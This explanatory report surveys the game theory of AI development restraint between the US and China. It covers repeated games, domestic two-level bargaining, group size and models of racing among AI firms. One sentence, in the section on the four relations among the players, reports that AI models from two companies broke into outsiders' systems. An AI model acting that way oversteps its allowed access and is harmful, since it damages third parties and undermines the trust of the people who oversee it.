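# Restraint between rival AI powers when there are many players: competing firms, two-level bargaining and third countries

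## The players: two rival states, their AI companies and everyone else

Restraint in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) means building AI systems more slowly, or under stricter safety limits, than a developer could. It became a matter of diplomacy because companies in two rival states, the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and each state fears slowing down alone. Development at full speed is usually called racing, and holding development to the rate at which safety work advances is called pacing. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts at pacing, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent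 gave the common objection that the United States cannot pause because China will not.

Discussions of restraint between the two countries often start from a standard model of this objection in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### One round, then many

The model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In AI, cooperating means restraint, and defecting means developing faster or less safely than an agreement or understanding allows. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting while the other cooperates, R (reward) for each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, and S (sucker) for cooperating while the other defects. Here T = 5,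 R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell below gives the US payoff first, then China's.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so it races. This is Bessent's case. If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it still races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by restraining. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, but any four numbers in the order T > R > P > S give the same result in a single round. Their sizes start to matter when the players meet more than once.

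In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the defence budgets of military rivals and the prices of two competing firms as examples that fit a repeated game better than a single round. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The pair did not defect in every round, though in theory they should have. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it because there is no later round in which the other can respond. Their choices in the round before then cannot affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails when the players never know that a given round is the last.

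Reciprocity then becomes possible, with each side restraining itself as long as the other does and defecting if the other defects. Whether it holds depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The mathematics is nearly the same whether δ represents impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

Take the harshest form of reciprocity, in which a player answers one defection by defecting for ever. If both restrain, each gets R in every round, which is worth

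R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint pays at least as well if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, restraint and defection are each worth 6. At 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and defection 9, while at 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and defection about 5.7.

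Players must be more patient for milder replies to sustain restraint. Tit for tat, which won both computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player facing it can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to mutual restraint, collecting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Restraint does at least as well only if δ is at least two thirds. Even the harshest reply can't bring the threshold below 0.5, because a punished player can always get 1 a round by racing.

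A high δ makes restraint possible but not certain. If both players race in every round, neither has a reason to change course alone, so the repeated game has bad stable outcomes as well as good ones. Repetition would also support restraint less if players believed that one side could win outright, because a player who expects no later rounds gives them no weight. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario of this kind, in which a US national project seeks unilateral control over AI development.

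### Four assumptions

The two-player version assumes that there are two players, that each acts as a single unit, that each sees what the other did, and that nobody else matters.

The number of players matters because it changes whom punishment hurts. When there are only two, a player who races in response to a defection hurts only the defector. When there are five, racing also hurts the three who kept their word, and they may then race in response.

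Reciprocity works less well when the players can't see each other's moves clearly, because each responds to what the other appears to have done. Suppose two players use tit for tat, but each slips in one round out of a hundred, defecting by mistake or misreading the other. One slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game, their average payoff with these numbers falls from 3 a round to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose at random.

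Outsiders can change the payoffs. Each side earns 3 from mutual restraint on the assumption that the two states alone determine how safe or dangerous AI becomes. If developers elsewhere race ahead while Washington and Beijing hold back, restraint is worth less to both. If its payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

The assumption that a state acts as a single player has been criticised the longest. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, objected that a government's top officials disagree about what the national interest requires on nearly all important issues. He proposed treating "the state" as a plural noun. He also cited Robert Strauss, the US negotiator in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, who recalled spending as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

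### Games inside games

In Putnam's two-level game, a government must satisfy a foreign counterpart and its own domestic constituents at once. At the national level, groups press the government for policies they like, and politicians build coalitions among them. At the international level, the government tries to keep its ability to satisfy those groups while limiting the damage from events abroad.

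Putnam's leading example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of these commitments. Putnam found that a faction inside each government had wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been too weak to get it alone. On this account, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt let others push him into a stimulus he privately favoured. A model with three unified states would leave out these factions and treat the deal as an exchange of concessions. Putnam concedes that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit, and Bonn was unusually successful. Still, the episode shows why a domestic split need not be an obstacle to agreement.

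The wider idea is nested games. In *Nested Games and Rationality*, Tsebelis (1990) tries to explain choices that look like mistakes. He argues that an observer watches one game while the actor plays in a network of them, so a move that loses in the observed game may be the best one overall. In the Finnish presidential election of 1956, the Socialists could have stopped Urho Kekkonen, whom they opposed, by withdrawing their own candidate. They kept him in the race, and Kekkonen won by 151 votes to 149. The Socialist leaders would have had to explain to their activists why they had withdrawn a successful candidate, and this second game inside the party made withdrawal the worse choice overall.

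In AI, rival states are players in a nested game, because the firms within each state are also playing a game with one another. A government may seem irrational in negotiations because it is responding to a contest at home, and a company may break with its government's stated policy simply to keep up with a domestic competitor.

### The players in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Meta and xAI are among their competitors. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Moonshot AI, which released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Chinese companies specialise in open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone can run and modify them, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs private. How far apart these developers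 are in capability is disputed.

Several offices share responsibility for AI policy in the US government. President Donald Trump sets the overall position, Bessent took charge of the planned AI talks with China, and Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Outside the administration, members of Congress have demanded hearings on AI incidents, state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. In China, authority runs through the Communist Party under President Xi Jinping, whose meetings with Trump in 2026 put AI on the two governments' agenda. The Center for American Progress argues that the party has a selfish motive for restraint because an uncontrolled AI system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. This is an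 inference about Beijing's interests, though Xi has said publicly that AI must stay under human control.

The other players include developers in third countries (any state other than the United States and China), such as Mistral AI in France, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model and builds on it. They also include governments that the two powers are trying to recruit. The United States is doing this through Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain initiative, and China through the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

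### Four relations among them

The Center for American Progress describes two races, one among the laboratories in each home market and one between the two countries. In the domestic race, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be at a disadvantage if it is the only one that does. In 2026 Anthropic declared that the world would benefit from a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing the whole industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote in favour of coordinated slowing. Both companies paused training after disclosing in July that their models had broken into outsiders' systems, and both largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

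Each government also deals with its own firms. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, predicted in 2025 that governments would move closer to AI companies as AI became more strategically important. This has begun in the United States. According to the Center for American Progress, the government used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank calls the arrangement effectively a secret licensing system. Chinese open-weight models are exempt, so within the United States the government has restricted American releases more tightly than Chinese ones.

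Beijing objects to American export controls on advanced semiconductors, and Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Ahead of the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post asking the United States to show first that any rules would be equally effective against its own companies. Many observers took the post as a list of Chinese conditions. The request to the United States links bargaining between the states to what each can do at home.

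The actions of all these players affect outsiders. A Chinese company that publishes its model's parameters makes them available to developers in every country, including those its government may later want to restrain. Any joint testing regime between Washington and Beijing would affect American allies, and the Center for American Progress expects the United States to consult them before seriously considering one.

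The tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising simulates several of these relations at once, with people playing the two governments and firms such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The firms generally raced one another, and they stressed safety to governments while often putting it second internally. Blocs tended to form along national lines. Cooperation was hard, and usually came only when governments imposed it by nationalising the companies or partnering with them. The findings are weak evidence about what real companies would do, because they rest on the recollections of the people who ran the games, and the players were acting parts. They do suggest that the two-player picture may describe a race well only in its late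 stages, after governments have taken control of their firms.

### Five views and the questions that divide them

Disagreement about restraint is largely about which of these relations decides the outcome. Some hold that the companies are the real players and that there are too many of them for voluntary restraint, so only a common rule that binds every developer at once can slow them. Advocates of a bargain between Washington and Beijing answer that the two governments can together restrain the developers that matter, and that reciprocity between them can hold. Others expect domestic politics to decide the outcome, because a government can promise only what its own side will accept and can keep only the promises it can enforce. Another group would include third countries in any bargain, since developers there could free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves.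 Finally, some critics hold that reciprocity is the wrong model, because AI development does not meet the conditions under which the threat of retaliation in kind makes each side keep its commitments.

These positions differ on three factual questions. The first is how many developers are close enough to the frontier to break a bargain. If only a handful are, all in two countries, the two-player game is a fair approximation, and each additional capable developer elsewhere makes it a worse one. The second is whether Washington and Beijing can bind their own companies. A government that cannot do so may defect without wishing to, and the other government will have trouble telling this from bad faith. The third is whether the other players can identify a defector and respond without ending cooperation for all. With two players, responding to a visible breach is simple, but with many, there must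 be a way to punish one company or country while the rest continue to restrain themselves.

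## The case that the companies are the players and there are too many of them

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies said publicly that their industry was improving its systems too fast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details still needed work. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These promises allow inspection but do not limit how fast either company improves its systems.

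Their reason was that each company can slow its own pace but not its rivals'. A company that paused alone could fall years behind, and the danger would remain because the others would carry on. Existing commitments make stopping even more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on whether these work over the long term.

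The employees who signed the open letter on pacing asked the US government to act, which fits the view that the companies are the players and there are too many of them. The case for a common rule relies on the old claim that cooperation gets harder as a group grows. That claim holds only under certain conditions, so the strength of the case depends on whether AI development meets them.

### When more players make restraint harder

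Economists study group cooperation with the public-goods game. Each of n players starts a round with one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, between 1 and n, and all n players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. A player who contributes a unit gets back only r/n of it, which is less than 1, so keeping it always leaves that player with more in a single round. Yet each player ends with r if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does. In AI, contributing stands for restraint and the pot for the safety that restraint produces.

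In the notation of the two-player game, R = r, P = 1, and a lone defector gets T = 1 + r(n − 1)/n. Suppose there is perfect monitoring, meaning that every player sees every move, and that all players stop contributing for ever once anyone keeps a unit. The condition for restraint is then the familiar one:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

With r = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 for two players, 0.50 for three and 0.60 for six. It keeps rising towards 1/r, or 0.67, as players are added but never exceeds it, so even a very large group could sustain restraint if its players were patient enough.

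The threshold rises because the players divide the pot, so a contributed unit is worth 0.75 to each of two players but only 0.25 to each of six. If each contributed unit instead gives every player a fixed amount m, however many players there are, the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)). The threshold then falls as the group grows, because a defector loses the contributions of more players.

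| Players | Threshold when players split the benefit (r = 1.5) | Threshold when each gets a fixed benefit (m = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

So the number of players alone does not make cooperation fail. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation. With any number of players, repetition can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-round game, provided that another round is likely enough. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as it does with two players.

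Restraint in AI resembles both versions of the game. As with the fixed benefit, avoiding a catastrophe is worth as much to a company when five others also survive as when only one does. But if each company accounts for a smaller part of the total danger as more enter, each one's restraint adds less safety, which is like the divided pot. The simple game also leaves out commercial leadership, which a company can gain only at the expense of others.

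### Why large groups fail anyway

The thresholds above assume that players never misread each other. Suppose instead that each player has a 2% chance per round of having its restraint mistaken for defection. With n players, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 4.0% with two players and 14.9% with eight. If one alarm ends cooperation for good, restraint lasts 25 rounds on average with two players and fewer than seven with eight.

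Players who expect an early collapse also have less reason to hold back today. If q is the chance of a false alarm, and players always notice a real defection, the condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With r = 1.5, false alarms raise the threshold for δ from 0.33 to 0.35 for two players and from 0.62 to 0.73 for eight. Waiting for a second alarm before responding would avoid some of these collapses, but a real defector would then go unpunished for longer. The 2% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often AI companies misjudge one another.

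Punishment in a group also hurts the players who kept their word. In a public-goods game with six players and r = 1.5, if one player keeps its unit while the other five contribute, the defector gets 2.25 and each contributor gets 1.25. If the five retaliate by keeping their units too, all six get 1, so retaliation leaves each of the five 0.25 worse off per round. With two players, a contributor facing a defector gets 0.75 and can raise that to 1 by retaliating. A defector therefore has more reason to hope it will go unpunished in a group of six than in a pair.

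If they do, they tolerate a free rider, and their own cooperation becomes more fragile. The five remaining contributors get 1.25 each instead of 1.5, so they have less to lose if cooperation collapses, and the threshold among them rises from 0.60 to 0.75. A second free rider would reduce each contributor's payoff to 1, the same as if nobody cooperated, so the group can tolerate only one. Every member would prefer to be the free rider.

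*The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, models this problem. Individuals meet in groups of a given size and play repeatedly, and some cooperate only if enough of the others did so in the previous round. Those who insist that everyone cooperate are safe from exploitation, but they rarely meet a group that satisfies them. If one individual in ten is this strict, a strict individual paired at random with one other has a 1 in 10 chance of a suitable partner. In a group of six, the chance that all five others are suitable is 1 in 100,000. Those who tolerate some defectors get cooperation started more easily, but free riders then prosper at their expense. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity become extremely restrictive as groups grow. AI companies are not grouped at random, and their leaders can talk before they act,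 so getting started is probably easier for them than in the model, but they still face the problem of how many defectors to tolerate.

Mancur Olson had reached a similar conclusion about groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group receives a small share of whatever the group achieves, so each has little reason to contribute. His argument fits the divided pot but is weaker where benefits do not shrink as more members share them. Olson also noted an exception when one member gains so much from the common good that it provides the good alone. An AI company that expected to bear most of the loss from a disaster would be in that position, and would hold back whatever its rivals did.

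### Experiments with two, three, four and more

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, reports an experiment in which groups of two to five people played sellers in a market. Over many rounds, each seller chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Sellers earn the most together by holding output down, but each can earn more by expanding its own output, so restraint has the same structure as in a public-goods game. Pairs managed some restraint. Groups of three tended to produce what theory predicts when each seller maximizes its own profit. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced almost as much as a perfectly competitive market would.

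Impatience does not explain such a sharp change. In a market where price falls in a straight line with output, the patience threshold for sustained restraint is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which is 0.53 for two sellers and 0.61 for four. Such a small rise would matter only to players whose patience lay between the two figures. The result fits better with the problems of misreading and punishment, since a seller in a group of four has a harder time knowing how to respond when the price drops. The sellers also made their decisions without discussion, whereas companies can negotiate and sign agreements, so the experiment is mainly evidence about silent coordination.

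Experiments with public-goods games support the distinction between a divided and a fixed benefit. Mark Isaac and James Walker, in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), compared groups of four and ten over ten rounds. Each unit contributed returned 0.30 to every member in some groups and 0.75 in others, regardless of group size. With the low return, the groups of ten contributed more than the groups of four, and with the high return, size made little difference. Larger groups contributed less mainly when their size reduced what each member got back from a contribution.

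In an experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, groups of three language models played a similar game, a public-goods game whose payoffs match r = 1.5 and n = 3, so the threshold was 0.50. The probability of another round was 0.8, well above the threshold, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. Their explanations referred to influencing the other players less often than they did in other games.

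Tewolde and colleagues also compared repetition with other ways of sustaining cooperation, across four games of which only this one had more than two players. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), six models averaged 0.59 when they met the same partners repeatedly, 0.70 when they could delegate their moves to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to conduct. When partners changed every round and the models saw only one another's records, the average fell to 0.32 or lower. These results favour binding arrangements over reciprocity, although the gap nearly disappeared in a simulated population where the more successful models spread, because repetition then also produced almost full cooperation.

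Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested a game designed to resemble AI development. In each round, every player chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate reward. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends after each round with probability 0.2. The leader wins a prize of 100, but the larger the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, the more likely it is to lose everything. In 180 races among copies of the same model, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

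Pham and colleagues do not attribute this to group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. For example, when everyone chose Safe, the payoff per round was 0.33 with three players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. A check of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so a choice of Unsafe may not reflect strategy. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence that larger groups race harder, and none that they don't. In the two-player version, played by 341 people, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. This is consistent with reciprocity, though even the best statistical fit predicted individual choices only slightly better than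 chance.

### From groups to AI companies

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report, 2016 journal article) was an early application of this concern to AI. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which is powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a certain capability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins, but the less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team dislikes seeing a rival win. In the model, adding teams or increasing enmity can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

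A surprising result of the 2013 model is that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see what it would gain by cutting corners. In a repeated game, by contrast, seeing the other side's conduct makes restraint possible. But the 2013 model has a single race, which ends when someone wins, so no team can answer another's conduct in a later round. Knowledge of capabilities can then only intensify the competition. According to the EA Forum's *AI race* entry, the model applies to any technology in which the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can move faster by relaxing precautions.

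Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since modeled a race of this kind numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers N companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

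A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's business. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business worth B, and one of them wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Slowing capability research is useful because safety knowledge keeps accumulating in the meantime. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. (A cumulative hazard of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of about 11%.) The question is how large V must be for a company to accept the delay.

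Consider a company that speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier.

1. Its own development adds V to the hazard it creates. Since it accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, everyone's danger rises by V/N.

2. It gains r from having its money a month sooner, where r is now a monthly discount rate of 0.25% and has nothing to do with the multiplier in the public-goods game. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies running level, a month's lead raises one company's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 35%.

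3. The company keeps speeding up until cost and gain are equal, at V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

This is the racing hurdle. A company accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts hazard by at least this much. Under a common rule all companies slow together, so they count the whole hazard and none gains ground. The hurdle is then r.

The table below shows the results when Gan's prize is worth three times each company's other business (Π = 3B). Its first three columns of figures add up to the hurdle, in percent a month.

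| | Discounting | Hazard that falls on others | Contest for the prize | Hurdle | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
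| Four racing companies | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Most of the hurdle comes from the contest. Each additional company is one more rival from whom the prize can be won, and Gan proves that this effect outweighs the prize's shrinking share of the total. The companies that race in this model know about the danger and dislike it, but they speed up because each keeps all the gains from its own speed and bears only part of the risk.

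### How much depends on the assumptions

The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three companies spend half their computing power on research. The contest therefore has to account for whatever discounting and shared hazard do not explain, which is one reason its effect looks so large.

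The gap is smaller under other assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, three racing companies face a hurdle of 1.7% a month instead of 8.3%, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that probability is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on spending half their computing power on research. People who think the danger is small have no reason to accept the large numbers in the table.

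The result also changes if adding a company adds danger. Gan's main version spreads a fixed total hazard across the companies, so each new entrant reduces every company's stake in its own safety, as with the divided pot. In an alternative version, each company's development carries the same hazard however many others there are, as in the game with a fixed benefit. The part of the hurdle due to shared hazard then stops rising with the number of companies, and the part due to the contest peaks at three. With Gan's other figures, the hurdle is 7.5% for two companies, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so beyond three, each company races slightly less hard. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, because there are more places where a catastrophe could start.

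The alternative version is probably more realistic, since a new laboratory brings its own models and its own chances of losing control of them. The remaining conclusion is therefore weaker than the headline result. More companies mean more danger in these calculations, but not necessarily because each company behaves worse.

Another restriction matters more for reciprocity, because Gan's companies each choose one share of research and keep it throughout. None can slow down on condition that others do, or speed up when a rival breaks a promise, so the model excludes the strategies that make restraint possible in a repeated game. Gan acknowledges that letting strategies change over time could alter the results, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows two firms to change speed at every moment. Gan's conclusion that voluntary pledges fail is therefore about companies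 that cannot retaliate. The case that retaliation would fail too depends on the earlier points about false alarms and indiscriminate punishment.

### When one company holds back

Even so, the model helps explain what a single company's restraint can achieve. Suppose one of three companies cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, 0.06% of its computing power. Its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint achieves a similar share, since a company that cuts its research to 10% gets 30% of the reduction that a common 10% limit would achieve.

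The rivals slow a little because the prize is now easier to win, but they are still racing each other. They might even have sped up. Gan shows that when one company eases off slightly from an equal position, the others slow down only if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to each company's other business, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies. With two companies, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times each company's other business, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. One company's restraint therefore leads the other to slow down when there are two, and is less likely to have this effect as more join, even though no company in the model is reciprocating. This result covers only small cuts, and larger ones can have a different effect, as they do with three companies.

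A joint pledge without enforcement would also fail in the model. If all three companies promised to stay at the level of the common rule, each would speed up again, because one more month of delay would reduce hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% reduction it needs before it prefers to wait.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how much research the companies do, so their hurdle stays at 8.3% a month and the race continues at the same speed. Audits could still lower the risk if they made companies spend more on safety. But when Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies respond to the reduced danger by raising research from 50% to 75% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to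 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1%. If audits made safety research more productive instead, the companies would lose between 26% and 34% of the gain by going faster. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, so these results apply to the race and are little guide to the accord's other benefits.

A common rule could be looser than an almost complete stop. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year. Under this rule, companies would spend 7.7% of their computing power on research, takeoff would last 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%. A politically plausible rule might thus reduce the risk much less than the rule in the table, which lowers it to 6%, though more than one company can by itself.

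The other arrangement that slows companies in the model is an idealized form of open source, where every company publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each company's research also moves the frontier for everyone, so the company faces all the danger it adds. The hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule, without anybody setting a limit.

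Real publication falls short of this ideal. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private again has a reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The open-weight models that Chinese companies release don't meet the ideal either, because publishing a finished model discloses little about the research under way on the next one. Persuading every company to publish everything is itself a cooperation problem, since a company that withholds its findings while reading everyone else's wins the race.

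### A fixed pool of talent and chips

In Gan's model each new company adds its own computing power to the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level.) Each firm splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster, called "doom" in the paper, but delays AGI's arrival.

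Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes each firm put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety, so the industry as a whole becomes faster and more dangerous. In Gan's alternative version, where each company's hazard is fixed, companies can slow somewhat as their number grows. In the fixed-pool version, more firms unambiguously push each one towards speed.

Which assumption fits AI better depends on how new companies form. When researchers leave one laboratory to found another, and both then compete for the same chips, an existing pool of resources is divided. The pool grows when a large company or a government enters with new money. Both happen, and total danger rises in either case under the two models.

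Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives can warn about the technology and build it at full speed without contradicting themselves.

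They are more hopeful than Gan about unilateral restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, because a firm can reverse its policy in a board meeting. In Gan's three-company example, rivals also slow down, but only part of the way, and they may speed up if the prize is small. The two models therefore disagree about how much one firm can achieve by example, and neither is backed by evidence from real firms that could settle the disagreement.

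Their policy advice also differs. Gan proposes a binding limit on research for every company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider consolidation, a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, and restrictions on resources such as computing power. They find that those restrictions can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend part of them on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

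### Whom a common rule protects

That suggestion is what worries critics of a common rule. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let them capture the regulation of AI. Meta was a competitor that published its models' weights, so LeCun was not neutral, but the complaint does not depend on who makes it. Companies already in the lead can afford lawyers, auditors and licences more easily than newcomers can, and a limit on research would preserve their lead. Gan notes that when all companies comply equally, their order of arrival stays the same.

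The economics of the common rule partly supports the critics. Gan's benchmark is the research share that maximises the companies' joint payoff, which is also what a cartel would choose. It leaves out both consumers, who would wait longer for better models, and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone outside the industry. Gan concedes that the model has no prices, so it cannot show whether consumers would gain when companies shift computing power from research to serving them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, has warned that the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, even though the accord covers safety controls and not speed.

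Supporters can reply that their theory predicts self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may back industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company trapped in a race it would rather not run benefits from a rule and also has an honest reason to want one. Its motives therefore reveal little about whether the rule is good, and the rule's content is a better guide. A limit that applies only to the most capable systems restricts the leaders most and leaves a start-up alone until it catches up, while expensive paperwork for every developer burdens start-ups most.

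Some conflict between competition and safety remains, because additional companies raise the total danger in both models. A rule that keeps newcomers away from the frontier therefore reduces risk partly by reducing competition. Anyone who accepts the models has to decide how much competition to give up for safety. Those who put the probability of catastrophe at a few percent can reasonably refuse to give up much, and by Gan's calculations the racing problem is much smaller at that probability.

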